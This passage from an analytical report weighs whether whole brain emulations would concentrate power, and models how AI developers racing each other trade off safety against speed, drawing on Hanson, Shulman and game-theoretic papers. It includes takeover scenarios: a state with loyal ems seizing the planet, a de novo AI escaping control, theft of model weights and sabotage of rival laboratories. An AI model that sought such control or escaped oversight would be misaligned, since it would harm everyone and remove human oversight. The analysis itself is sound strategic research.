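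Once one group had a sane and cooperative em, money would pour into the race. Rivals with a very different method would have to retool, but Hanson couldn't imagine many different methods, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Another team might then overtake it in cutting costs, which takes thousands of small improvements. The leader would also start selling ems as soon as they were cheaper than some profession's wages, even if this caused leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. Its country might come to dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson thought nobody could take over the world unless a powerful cartel or world government already existed.

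The number of projects matters less here than how much information leaks between them. Suppose 36 groups each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 30%, but the chance that two or more do is only 5%. (This calculation uses Hanson's numbers but is not his.) The first group to succeed would usually have no rival for years unless the others learned from it.

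Hanson thought rivals would learn from the leader. In his view, humans got so far ahead of other animals because the animals couldn't copy human innovations, while farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, which sounds like a way to get far ahead of competitors, but he lost most of his funding a few years later.

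Ems fit this history less well than most inventions do. Engelbart's tools were a little useful at first and became more useful as thousands of people improved them. But a slight improvement can take an em from being unable to do anybody's job to being able to do a whole profession's. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson accepted this, answering "Exactly" when Yudkowsky described a sharp threshold that would produce a "centralized economic shock".

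The number of groups near the threshold would depend on which technology arrives last. Hanson's *The Age of Em* expects a broad transition that people see coming if the last step is cheap computers, and a narrow one if it is brain scans or models of brain cells. Since experimental data are now the main barrier, a narrow transition looks more likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, $1–2 billion of components and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, which few organisations could afford. Cell models would probably need to be developed only once for the whole field, so a rival who got hold of the leader's models would mainly need its own scan, which would take a year, or three months with four times the equipment. Hanson's one-year lead therefore looks about right if the models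 leak, but too short otherwise.

### Loyal copies and nationalised projects

Shulman thought the first project could keep its secrets because it wouldn't have to hire anyone. It could scan a few experts who shared an ideology and replace its thousands of employees with millions of copies who would all want the same thing, at least at first. The copies would buy up hardware in several countries, make themselves about ten times cheaper to run, and use their wealth to lobby governments.

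He noted that companies such as Google and the hedge fund Renaissance keep technical secrets for months, and that armed forces keep them much longer when their people believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson replied that a for-profit project would choose people for their sanity and earning power, not their loyalty. He also doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

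Shulman thought ems would put biological humans permanently out of work and upset the military balance. He doubted that a government that understood this would leave such a project to a profit-seeking firm, any more than it would let private citizens own nuclear missiles. A leading state that ran the project itself could test its ems exhaustively for loyalty, put them in charge of military robots and have other ems improve the technology at enormous speed. Shulman imagined such a state extending its control over the rest of the planet after a matter of days.

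Hanson compared this reasoning to a paranoid rant, in which each side prepares for total war because it assumes the other is doing the same. He said nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas ems would beat their competitors by being cheaper, as most new technologies do. Shulman answered that he didn't think peace was impossible. But he argued that if a winner-take-all technology is in sight, the world has to rely on either treaties with inspections or the good intentions of whoever is ahead, and he preferred treaties.

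Shulman is probably right that governments would step in once they understood the importance of a working em. The serious rivals would then be the states with enough chips, perhaps a handful, and they would leak less than firms do. A takeover within days is much harder to believe, because the leader would need a huge amount of hardware. Shulman suggested that a secret project could pay for it by selling music, books and computer games made by fast ems, or could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms. But according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, all the AI hardware in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 ems at human speed, and 1% of it could run 20. Running a million ems on that 1% would require each em to use 50,000 times less computing power. Shulman's scenario therefore requires hardware to be far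 more plentiful when ems arrive than it is now.

### Does a head start compound?

The two also disagreed about whether the leader could turn a small advantage into a large one. Yudkowsky argued that the firm with the cheapest ems would get its research at cost while everybody else paid retail, and could use the saving to make its ems cheaper still.

Hanson objected that this ignores opportunity cost, which is what the firm could earn by using its ems for something else. In the earlier wage example, an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work sells for $100. If the firm uses that hour for its own research, it gives up $100 of revenue. A rival who hires the em pays $100 for the same hour, so neither has an advantage. Hanson added that if supplying yourself at cost were an advantage, firms would join huge cooperatives to buy from each other at wholesale prices. In practice, conglomerates are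 usually more efficient after they are broken up.

The objection is correct if the firm can sell every hour its ems could work. But Hanson expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept ems. If nobody is ready to buy an hour of an em's work, using it for research costs the firm only $1, while its rivals still have to pay human researchers $100. The leader could also wait. Shulman pointed out that a firm that sold its ems would probably lose control of the design, since intellectual property is hard to protect. He added that the firm would make far more money by improving the technology first. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies keep their code secret and sell only the service.

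So a head start could compound as long as cheap ems are not on open sale. How much it compounds depends on *p*, the exponent in Shulman's growth equation that determines how quickly research on ems makes emulated researchers cheaper. In the table, two identical projects start six months apart, each with an initial growth rate of 1 per year. The figures are this report's calculations from the earlier formulas, not Shulman's.

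| *p* | Leader's research stock relative to the rival's when the rival starts | When the leader's stock has grown 10-fold | When it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 6 times | 51 times |

The rival is always six months behind. This lag matters less and less if *p* is below 1, but soon decides the race if *p* is well above 1. Hanson expected *p* to start high and then fall, which would give the leader a large advantage for a while and then let the others catch up.

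Once an emulation economy exists, every laboratory can hire ems for about $1 an hour. The firm that built the first ems would then pay about the same as its rivals for researchers to work on de novo AI, though it might still have more money and hardware.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms gives a reason why the advantage might last. A firm can raise output by restarting ems from their most productive saved state, but only if the used copies accept deletion, because otherwise they keep using computing power. For a longer job, the firm could have an em study the material first, save it again, and then copy it to do the separate parts.

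Restarting from saved states would also keep the copies loyal. A group could put one em through staged temptations, inspect its software and save it once everyone was satisfied with its motives. Every copy would start with those motives, and the group would delete each one before experience changed them much. Shulman notes that even an em who cares only about her future selves has a reason to encourage loyalty among her copies. If she cares equally about two copies she is about to make, she will want them to care equally about each other.

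Competition would price out ems on subsistence wages who refuse deletion. If a superorganism gets 5% more work out of the same computer (an invented figure), it can offer almost 5% more rent, which those ems can't afford. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could make up most of the population of an unregulated market.

### Would shared values pay on a large scale?

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2012) that evolution and human organisations both achieve much more loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of a brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a team agrees more than a nation. He suspected that this is because shared values take a lot of work to maintain. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to drift, and somebody has to find and correct the differences. People who want exactly the same thing can also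 coordinate badly.

He also thought identical copies would innovate less. If one copy learns to run a chip factory and another learns to negotiate contracts, there may be no way to combine them into a single mind good at both. A group that keeps restarting one version has to choose an em that is fairly good at everything, and specialists would beat it at each task.

Finally, Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman attributed to shared values. Farmers have often faced starvation when their land didn't produce enough, without belonging to a superorganism. An em could agree before it was copied that each copy's life would end when that copy could no longer pay for its hardware. Ems would need property rights in any case to protect them from other clans, and enforcing the same rights within a clan would cost little more. In a note added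 to the post, he accepted that copies of one highly trained em would coordinate a bit better than other workers, but saw no reason for this to extend to whole civilisations.

Hanson and Shulman later came closer on the facts. In *The Age of Em*, most ems are short-lived copies who finish one task and then end, which they regard as something they choose not to remember rather than as death. Hanson thinks these copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, somewhat less than the severalfold gain Shulman had in mind, and he notes that the firm loses whatever they would have learned. So both expected competition to favour ems who accept deletion, but they still disagreed about whether such ems would combine into groups large enough to dominate the world.

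Hanson has the better argument about jobs that require learning. A guard or inspector can start from the same saved state every morning, but a researcher who did so would forget yesterday's results and have to read about them in notes. If the laboratory lets its researchers keep what they learn, their values also have time to change. Superorganisms would therefore probably be better at guarding an AI laboratory than at doing its research.

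### Fewer racers, or more equal ones?

Some features of an emulation economy would reduce the number of developers racing to build de novo AI. *The Age of Em* expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, firms to be larger than today's and most ems to live in a few big city-states. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave a reason for this concentration in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*. An em can use money to make more copies of itself that share its goal, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity, whereas a billionaire today who manages people badly will probably build an unsuccessful organisation. *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the same point about AI, and imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers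 with copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Hanson expects em firms and cities to avoid depending on any single clan of copies. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he argues that the industrial economy could grow only by weakening family clans, which gave jobs to relatives instead of the best candidates and discouraged people from moving. Copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to favour each other.

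Today a company can get ahead by hiring a brilliant researcher, because its competitors then have to do without her. If every laboratory can rent a thousand copies of her emulation, talent will no longer separate them, and since the copies think alike, the laboratories may well try the same ideas in the same order. Hanson lists equal resources, shared standards and leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. What he calls lumpy design would widen the gaps between them, because a laboratory could still get ahead by making one crucial choice correctly.

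The laboratories would not be completely equal, because the most valuable version of a researcher is the one that has spent subjective decades inside the leading project, and that project wouldn't rent her out. A superorganism might not rent any of its members to a rival. If the best AI researchers all belonged to a single superorganism, the laboratories would differ more in talent than they do today.

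The number of laboratories also affects how far ahead the winner is. If each finishes at a random time within the same year, the winner's average lead is four months with two laboratories, two months with five and about 17 days with twenty. For ems running at 1,000 times human speed, 17 days would be almost 50 subjective years. If the laboratories all finished within six months because they had similar researchers and ideas, the average leads would be half as long.

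Leads might be much shorter. Hanson's one-year estimate was for human teams in an economy that doubles every 15 years, so it is about a fifteenth of the doubling time. A fifteenth of a one-month doubling time is two days. Training runs and chip factories wouldn't speed up that much, so two days is probably too short, but a leader one training run ahead would have a lead of only about three months. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to study whether developers this close together would cut safety work to win.

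### Would superorganisms take greater risks?

A race with only a few superorganisms might still be very dangerous, since Shulman's war example suggests they would accept losing 90% of their members. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley worried that rival groups of ems who fear each other may have reason to attack first, and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly.

Shulman's example is less convincing when there are more than two powers. If the economy doubles every month, a superorganism that has lost 90% of its hardware can rebuild it in just over three months. But powers that stayed out of the war will have grown tenfold in that time, so the attacker will still be a tenth of its former size relative to them. Hanson makes a similar distinction in *The Age of Em*, where ems need not fear death but do fear the destruction of war. The losses could also exceed 90%. Scientific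 American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if all ems lived in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could kill the whole population, although copies saved elsewhere might survive.

The example applies even less directly to the risk that a de novo AI escapes its makers' control. A superorganism doesn't mind losing members, because others carry on its aims. An AI that took over the world could destroy every copy and defeat those aims, so a superorganism would have as much reason to fear it as anyone else. The superorganism would take greater risks mainly where its saved copies were safe, for instance in sabotaging a rival's laboratory or fighting a war to stop a rival's AI. Joint inspection teams of copied monitors might make such a war unnecessary if the rivals agreed to them early enough.

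### Theft and publication

Everything so far assumes that each developer keeps control of its own computers and ems. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take it over. A thief could run copies on other people's machines straight away, without building chip factories, so nobody could be sure of keeping a lead.

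A thief might also steal the ems. *The Age of Em* calls this mind-theft and predicts that most ems would fear it. A rival who stole a leading researcher would get her years of training and everything she knew about the project. Schons estimates that an em would take up one to three petabytes. Copying her over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would therefore take between nine days and four weeks, which would give defenders time to notice. Copying a de novo AI with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes. (These times are calculated here, not taken from either source.) On those figures, a leader could protect its ems much more easily than the AI they were building, and might lose its whole lead shortly after finishing the AI.

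Developers could also give the technology away. Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing it would make emulation safer if the computers that run ems can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while computers are still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. Early ems would need so much hardware that a stolen or published design would be of little use to anyone without a large data centre.

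Publication would make it harder for one firm or state to take over by being the only one with ems. But it would also bring more developers into the race for de novo AI and narrow the gaps between them, so a careful project would lose the lead it might have used for safety work.

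## Would developers cut safety to win?

James Miller expected governments to cut safety in the race to build the first ems. In a guest post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he predicted that states would spend trillions of dollars on emulation projects once people could see that ems would eventually be cheap. He thought the American and Chinese militaries might then fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slowed down and made ems safe, but each would do better by taking huge chances with safety, whatever the other did, because this would raise its odds of winning. Miller hoped that the United States would be too far ahead for China to try, which would let the Americans go slowly, but he doubted this because China was growing so fast.

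Hanson answered that there need not be a "race" to "win". A week later he repeated his warning to Shulman that expecting a total war can bring one about. He added that people can describe any new technology as a war, since some gain more from it than others. Governments have wasted a lot of money on projects because officials said their region had to win some technology race. Hanson wanted em firms to seek profits and come to depend on each other, as most firms do. But he accepted that if powerful groups treated ems as a war, others might have to do the same.

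Yudkowsky replied that beliefs about war matter only for some technologies. If progress is smooth, nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate, even if developers share nothing. If it is somewhat steep, the leader will dominate unless developers share their discoveries. If it comes in sudden jumps, a developer who makes one more discovery can take over even if everyone has shared all earlier ones. He thought AI was in this last group.

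### What the loser loses

A simple game, which is not Miller's own, illustrates when he would be right about de novo AI. Two equally capable laboratories each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful laboratory never causes a disaster. A hasty one always beats a careful one, but it has a chance *d* of causing a disaster that ruins both. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

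Each team values a disaster at 0 and winning safely at 1. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rival. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind which of them wins safely.

| Value of each choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 − *e*/2 | (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) |
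| Haste | 1 − *d* | (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/2) |

Rushing is always better for a laboratory if its rival is also rushing, but if the rival is careful, rushing is better only when the chance of disaster, *d*, is less than half the enmity, *e*. Miller's dilemma exists when that condition is met. If the first AI takes the whole prize and losing is as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1, and each laboratory will rush at any risk below 50%. If the loser would still get 90% of what the winner gets, enmity is 0.1, and rushing against a careful rival is better only when the risk is below 5%.

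Above that threshold, both laboratories can stay careful as long as each trusts the other to do so. Hanson is then right that there need be no race, and that fear of one could start it, because each laboratory would still rush if it expected the other to.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this situation a trust dilemma and argue that states racing to build superintelligence would be in one. The usual case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence could overwhelm a nuclear power's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that it could provide this advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when developers would be most likely to lose control. A rival that understood this might also attack the project before it finished.

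This makes a race look much less attractive, but it doesn't quite establish a trust dilemma. An AI that can overwhelm armies makes losing the race worse and rushing more dangerous, so both *e* and *d* rise. For a trust dilemma, states would need to believe that *d* exceeds half of *e*, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe wouldn't persuade anyone to wait. In its winner-takes-all model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and so cancels out. It also cancels out in the right-hand column of the table, where both values contain the factor 1 − *d*, because a laboratory whose rival is sure to rush can't avoid the danger by being careful. The factor doesn't cancel in the left-hand column, where a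 careful laboratory prevents a disaster by staying careful. The paper's conclusion therefore seems right for a race that has already started, but too pessimistic about whether a race has to start.

### A race that the highest score wins

Real developers can cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team, including the winner. Enmity works as it does in the small game.

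Take two teams that know each other's capability, with a gap Δ between them. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The other team can outscore it only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than *s* − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The team behind has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as possible, but the other team would undercut it above Δ/*e*, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a special case of a more general model and add that the trailing team chooses 1 − *e* times the leader's safety.

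| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% |

At full enmity, the team behind would drop every precaution to win, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead allows. In the last row, the team behind could overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.95, but it would gain nothing because it already gets a payoff of 0.95 from the leader's safe success.

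A lead matters only in proportion to the time that safety takes. A gap of 1 equals the advantage that a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If total safety would delay a project by a year, a gap of 0.5 is a six-month lead and a gap of 0.05 is an 18-day lead.

### More teams, and more knowledge

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but teams win mainly by taking risks when it is small. The paper compares three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every capability. The percentages below come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas.

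| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

When teams know either nothing about anyone's capability or everything about everyone's, adding teams always raises the danger, except where it stays at zero. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and μ, the measure of how much capability matters, at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

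*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead, because they can't tell whether cutting a corner would win the race or just add risk. When all teams know where the others stand, the danger comes from races in which the top two are close, and those are common. Armstrong and colleagues still don't recommend secrecy in every case, since it makes trust harder to build, and public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low (as in the third row). They have more confidence in merging teams and reducing enmity.

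### When luck helps decide the winner

In this model the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Two exactly equal teams end up with no safety at all if there is any enmity between them. This prediction seems too pessimistic, because nobody knows in advance exactly which research will work.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the better team sometimes loses. The chance of winning depends on the difference in scores and on *m*, which they call decisiveness. When *m* is 6, a team with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the better team always wins, and the model gives the same result as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

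The paper doesn't give this case separately, but solving its model for two equal teams that know they are equal gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the teams keep full safety if *m* is 2 or less, and a third of it if *m* is 6. They keep some precautions because, in this case, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning.

Luck also changes how information affects risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge mainly shows weak teams that they are far behind, so they stop taking risks to catch up.

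They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented much of that race.

Their other main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they put speed first. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to decisiveness. But the war had also grown much worse by then, so greater enmity could explain it equally well.

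In their model, both teams take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues exclude. Each team bears the full burden of its own precautions, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

### When safety also helps a project

Both models treat safety purely as a handicap. But some safety work makes a product better, since an AI that does what its makers intend is easier to sell. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only *k* units instead of 1. By the same steps as before, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*). With a gap of 0.05 at full enmity, cutting *k* from 1 to 0.1 raises the leader's safety from 0.05 to 0.5. If safety costs nothing overall, the leader has no reason to cut it. (This extension is not in the paper.)

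*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. If neither is using the riskiest version yet, making the technology safer may lead them to start, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

In the small game, for example, if enmity is 0.6, rushing past a careful rival is worthwhile only when the risk of disaster from rushing is below 30%. At a risk of 35%, two laboratories that trust each other both stay careful, and there is no disaster. If engineers then reduce the risk to 25%, both rush, and the chance of disaster rises to 25%. Reducing the risk to 2% would also make both rush, but the chance of disaster would be only 2%.

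Stafford and his co-authors also argue that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a highly hostile state that is behind and fairly capable will gamble, and the danger falls if it draws level, because it can then compete without taking such large risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger gap always makes the leader safer. The results differ because their leader can always stop the other team from overtaking by giving up just enough safety, whereas in a race that involves luck, a desperate rival can gamble anyway.

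### Can rivals agree to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The model has four possible outcomes: both states pause out of self-interest, both race, they face a trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the state behind races alone. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level. A pause becomes more feasible as the states' fear of losing control grows relative to what they would gain by winning.

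In the small game, a 15% risk makes mutual restraint stable once enmity falls to 0.3. If the winner takes everything, this requires states to consider the gap between losing and a catastrophe at least 2.3 times as large as the gap between losing and a safe win. A government that believed an uncontrolled AI could kill its whole population should easily meet this condition, but it would not if it believed the same about a rival's victory.

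Armstrong and colleagues already allow for a catastrophe worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a change from earlier work. The all-or-nothing choice makes more difference. Two equal teams that can cut their safety by a thousandth will keep undercutting each other, whereas two states that must either pause completely or accept a 15% risk may well leave things as they are. A treaty with a few clear rules could make the real choice closer to all-or-nothing, if inspectors could detect small violations.

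Rivals can also respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

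Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. This is consistent with the finding that ignorance can be safer, because Armstrong and colleagues model a one-off race, in which knowing a rival's strength can only change how hard a team competes. In a continuing relationship, that knowledge also lets a firm detect cheating and race in response.

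All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. It paired more than 300 volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

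People often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%, and did so about as often as when it was 60%. The amount of risk they accepted in a separate test didn't predict their choices. People were much more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had, and this was the best predictor of their choices. Players who were behind also took more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker.

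The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond to a shared disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han also hadn't planned the analyses of opponents and position in advance. Still, the results support Hanson's worry that believing there is a race can start one. If people mostly copy their rival's last move, one reckless early choice could matter more than anyone's estimate of the danger.

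### Close rivals made of the same people

None of these models includes ems. They show the effect of a smaller gap or lower enmity, but whether an emulation economy would have either is conjecture.

If every laboratory can rent copies of the same researchers, the laboratories should be closer in capability. Suppose this halves μ, the range of possible capabilities, from 1 to 0.5 in a race between two teams that know each other's capability. At full enmity, the chance of disaster in the model rises from 67% to 83%. Enmity would have to fall by half to bring it back to 67%.

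Fast thinking can also change the gap by shortening the safety work as well as the lead. In the earlier example, a one-year safety programme, a tenth of which is waiting, takes ems 37 days at 1,000 times human speed. A laboratory that is one three-month training run ahead could finish it with weeks to spare, so in the model it is completely safe even at full enmity. A laboratory with a two-day lead has a gap of only 0.05, which at full enmity means a 95% chance of disaster. Ems would therefore make the race safer if they shortened safety work more than leads. This is plausible if leads depend mainly on long experiments, but not if rivals can steal the results.

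Shared ancestry might reduce enmity. A researcher may not much mind losing to a laboratory full of her own copies, particularly if they would use the AI as she would. But Hanson's remark that twins fight applies here too, and the researchers may not be the ones who decide how cautious to be. An owner with shares in every laboratory would lose little if a rival won. Hanson lists such shareholdings among the things that make competitors mind losing less, and they seem a more dependable way to reduce enmity than shared ancestry.

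For the workers, enmity could be very high. A clan on subsistence wages has little to lose from a disaster if it expects a rival's AI to replace it, and winning with its own AI might keep it alive. If such a clan ran a laboratory that was behind but still capable, it would be much like the desperate rival that Stafford and his co-authors describe.

Ems might also know more about each other. A copy knows roughly how good her twin at another laboratory is, though not what hardware the twin has or what the twin's experiments have found. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when μ is 3, the danger for two hostile teams rises from 15% if each knows only its own capability to 30% if each also knows the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect this knowledge to reduce the danger if luck played a large enough part in the race.

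It isn't clear how much luck would affect who wins. If AI needs thousands of small improvements, as Hanson thinks, good and bad luck should mostly average out, and the stronger laboratory would nearly always win. That would make a close race more dangerous, because a small advantage gained by cutting safety could decide it. If AI depends on one discovery that nobody knows how to find, luck would matter more, and cutting safety would improve a laboratory's chances less. Hanson's view of AI research is usually the more reassuring one, but here it implies more danger.

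Copies may be better at predicting each other's choices than each other's strength. In the models, each team takes its rival's choice as given and chooses its best response. But two copies restored from the same saved state and given the same information would probably decide the same way. Each could reason that if she cuts corners, the other will too, and in the small game two careful laboratories always do better than two hasty ones. This reasoning might encourage caution at the start of a race between equals. It would have less effect after the copies had spent decades apart, or if one was ahead of the other, since they would no longer face the same decision.

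Rapid growth might weaken restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a constant risk, racing is better for both firms unless the rate of disaster exceeds the growth in profits that they would give up by keeping to the pace of safety research. Suppose racing would double both firms' profits every month and the safe pace would double them every two months. The chance of disaster would have to be about 29% a month before pacing paid better. If racing raised profits by 40% a year and the safe pace by about half that rate, a chance of about 16% a year would be enough. (These examples apply their condition for firms that start level at the edge of what is safe.)

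But a firm would lose little by pausing while unfinished AI earned little, just as a nation would lose little by banning AI research then, so a much smaller risk could justify a pause. Firms would be most tempted to cut safety when the AI was almost good enough to replace ems and each firm expected to earn a fortune from it.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem at em speeds, because each researcher could do decades of undetected work in a month. Em inspectors of the kind Shulman proposed could detect such work sooner.

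The winner could also benefit from promising retirement to the workers its AI replaced. This would cost little and could give rival clans much less reason to gamble. The clans would have to believe the promise, so an agreement would need some form of enforcement in place before anyone won.

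## Do today's AI companies behave as the argument predicts?

AI companies in 2026 already own workers that they can copy at will. These workers are AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by writing code, running it and fixing errors, and they help build their own successors. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI estimates an upper bound, assuming cheap models, of nearly two billion agents that could soon exist. Epoch also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Hanson would expect falling prices where many owners can copy their workers, though better algorithms would also lower prices.

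Today's AI companies provide only a partial test of the argument about emulations. AI agents aren't copies of people, and they own nothing, earn nothing and can't vote. Their abilities are also patchy, whereas an em of a good engineer could do the engineer's whole job on the first day. The world economy still takes about 15 years to double, so a company that waits a month may lose ground to rivals but misses very little growth.

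AI agents are unfinished de novo AI, so a company that improves its product also improves its research staff. A laboratory staffed by ems couldn't improve its staff this way at first.

### How much faster is research going?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

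| Time the task would take a person | Agents finished unaided, March | Agents finished unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so agents may not have improved by this much. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. In the September report, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, another example of Amdahl's law.

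By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, but its researchers valued that time at much less than the same amount of human time. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, each person gets about two thirds more done. That makes a day of agent time worth about a fifth of a day of human time, though this is a rough calculation and not OpenAI's own.

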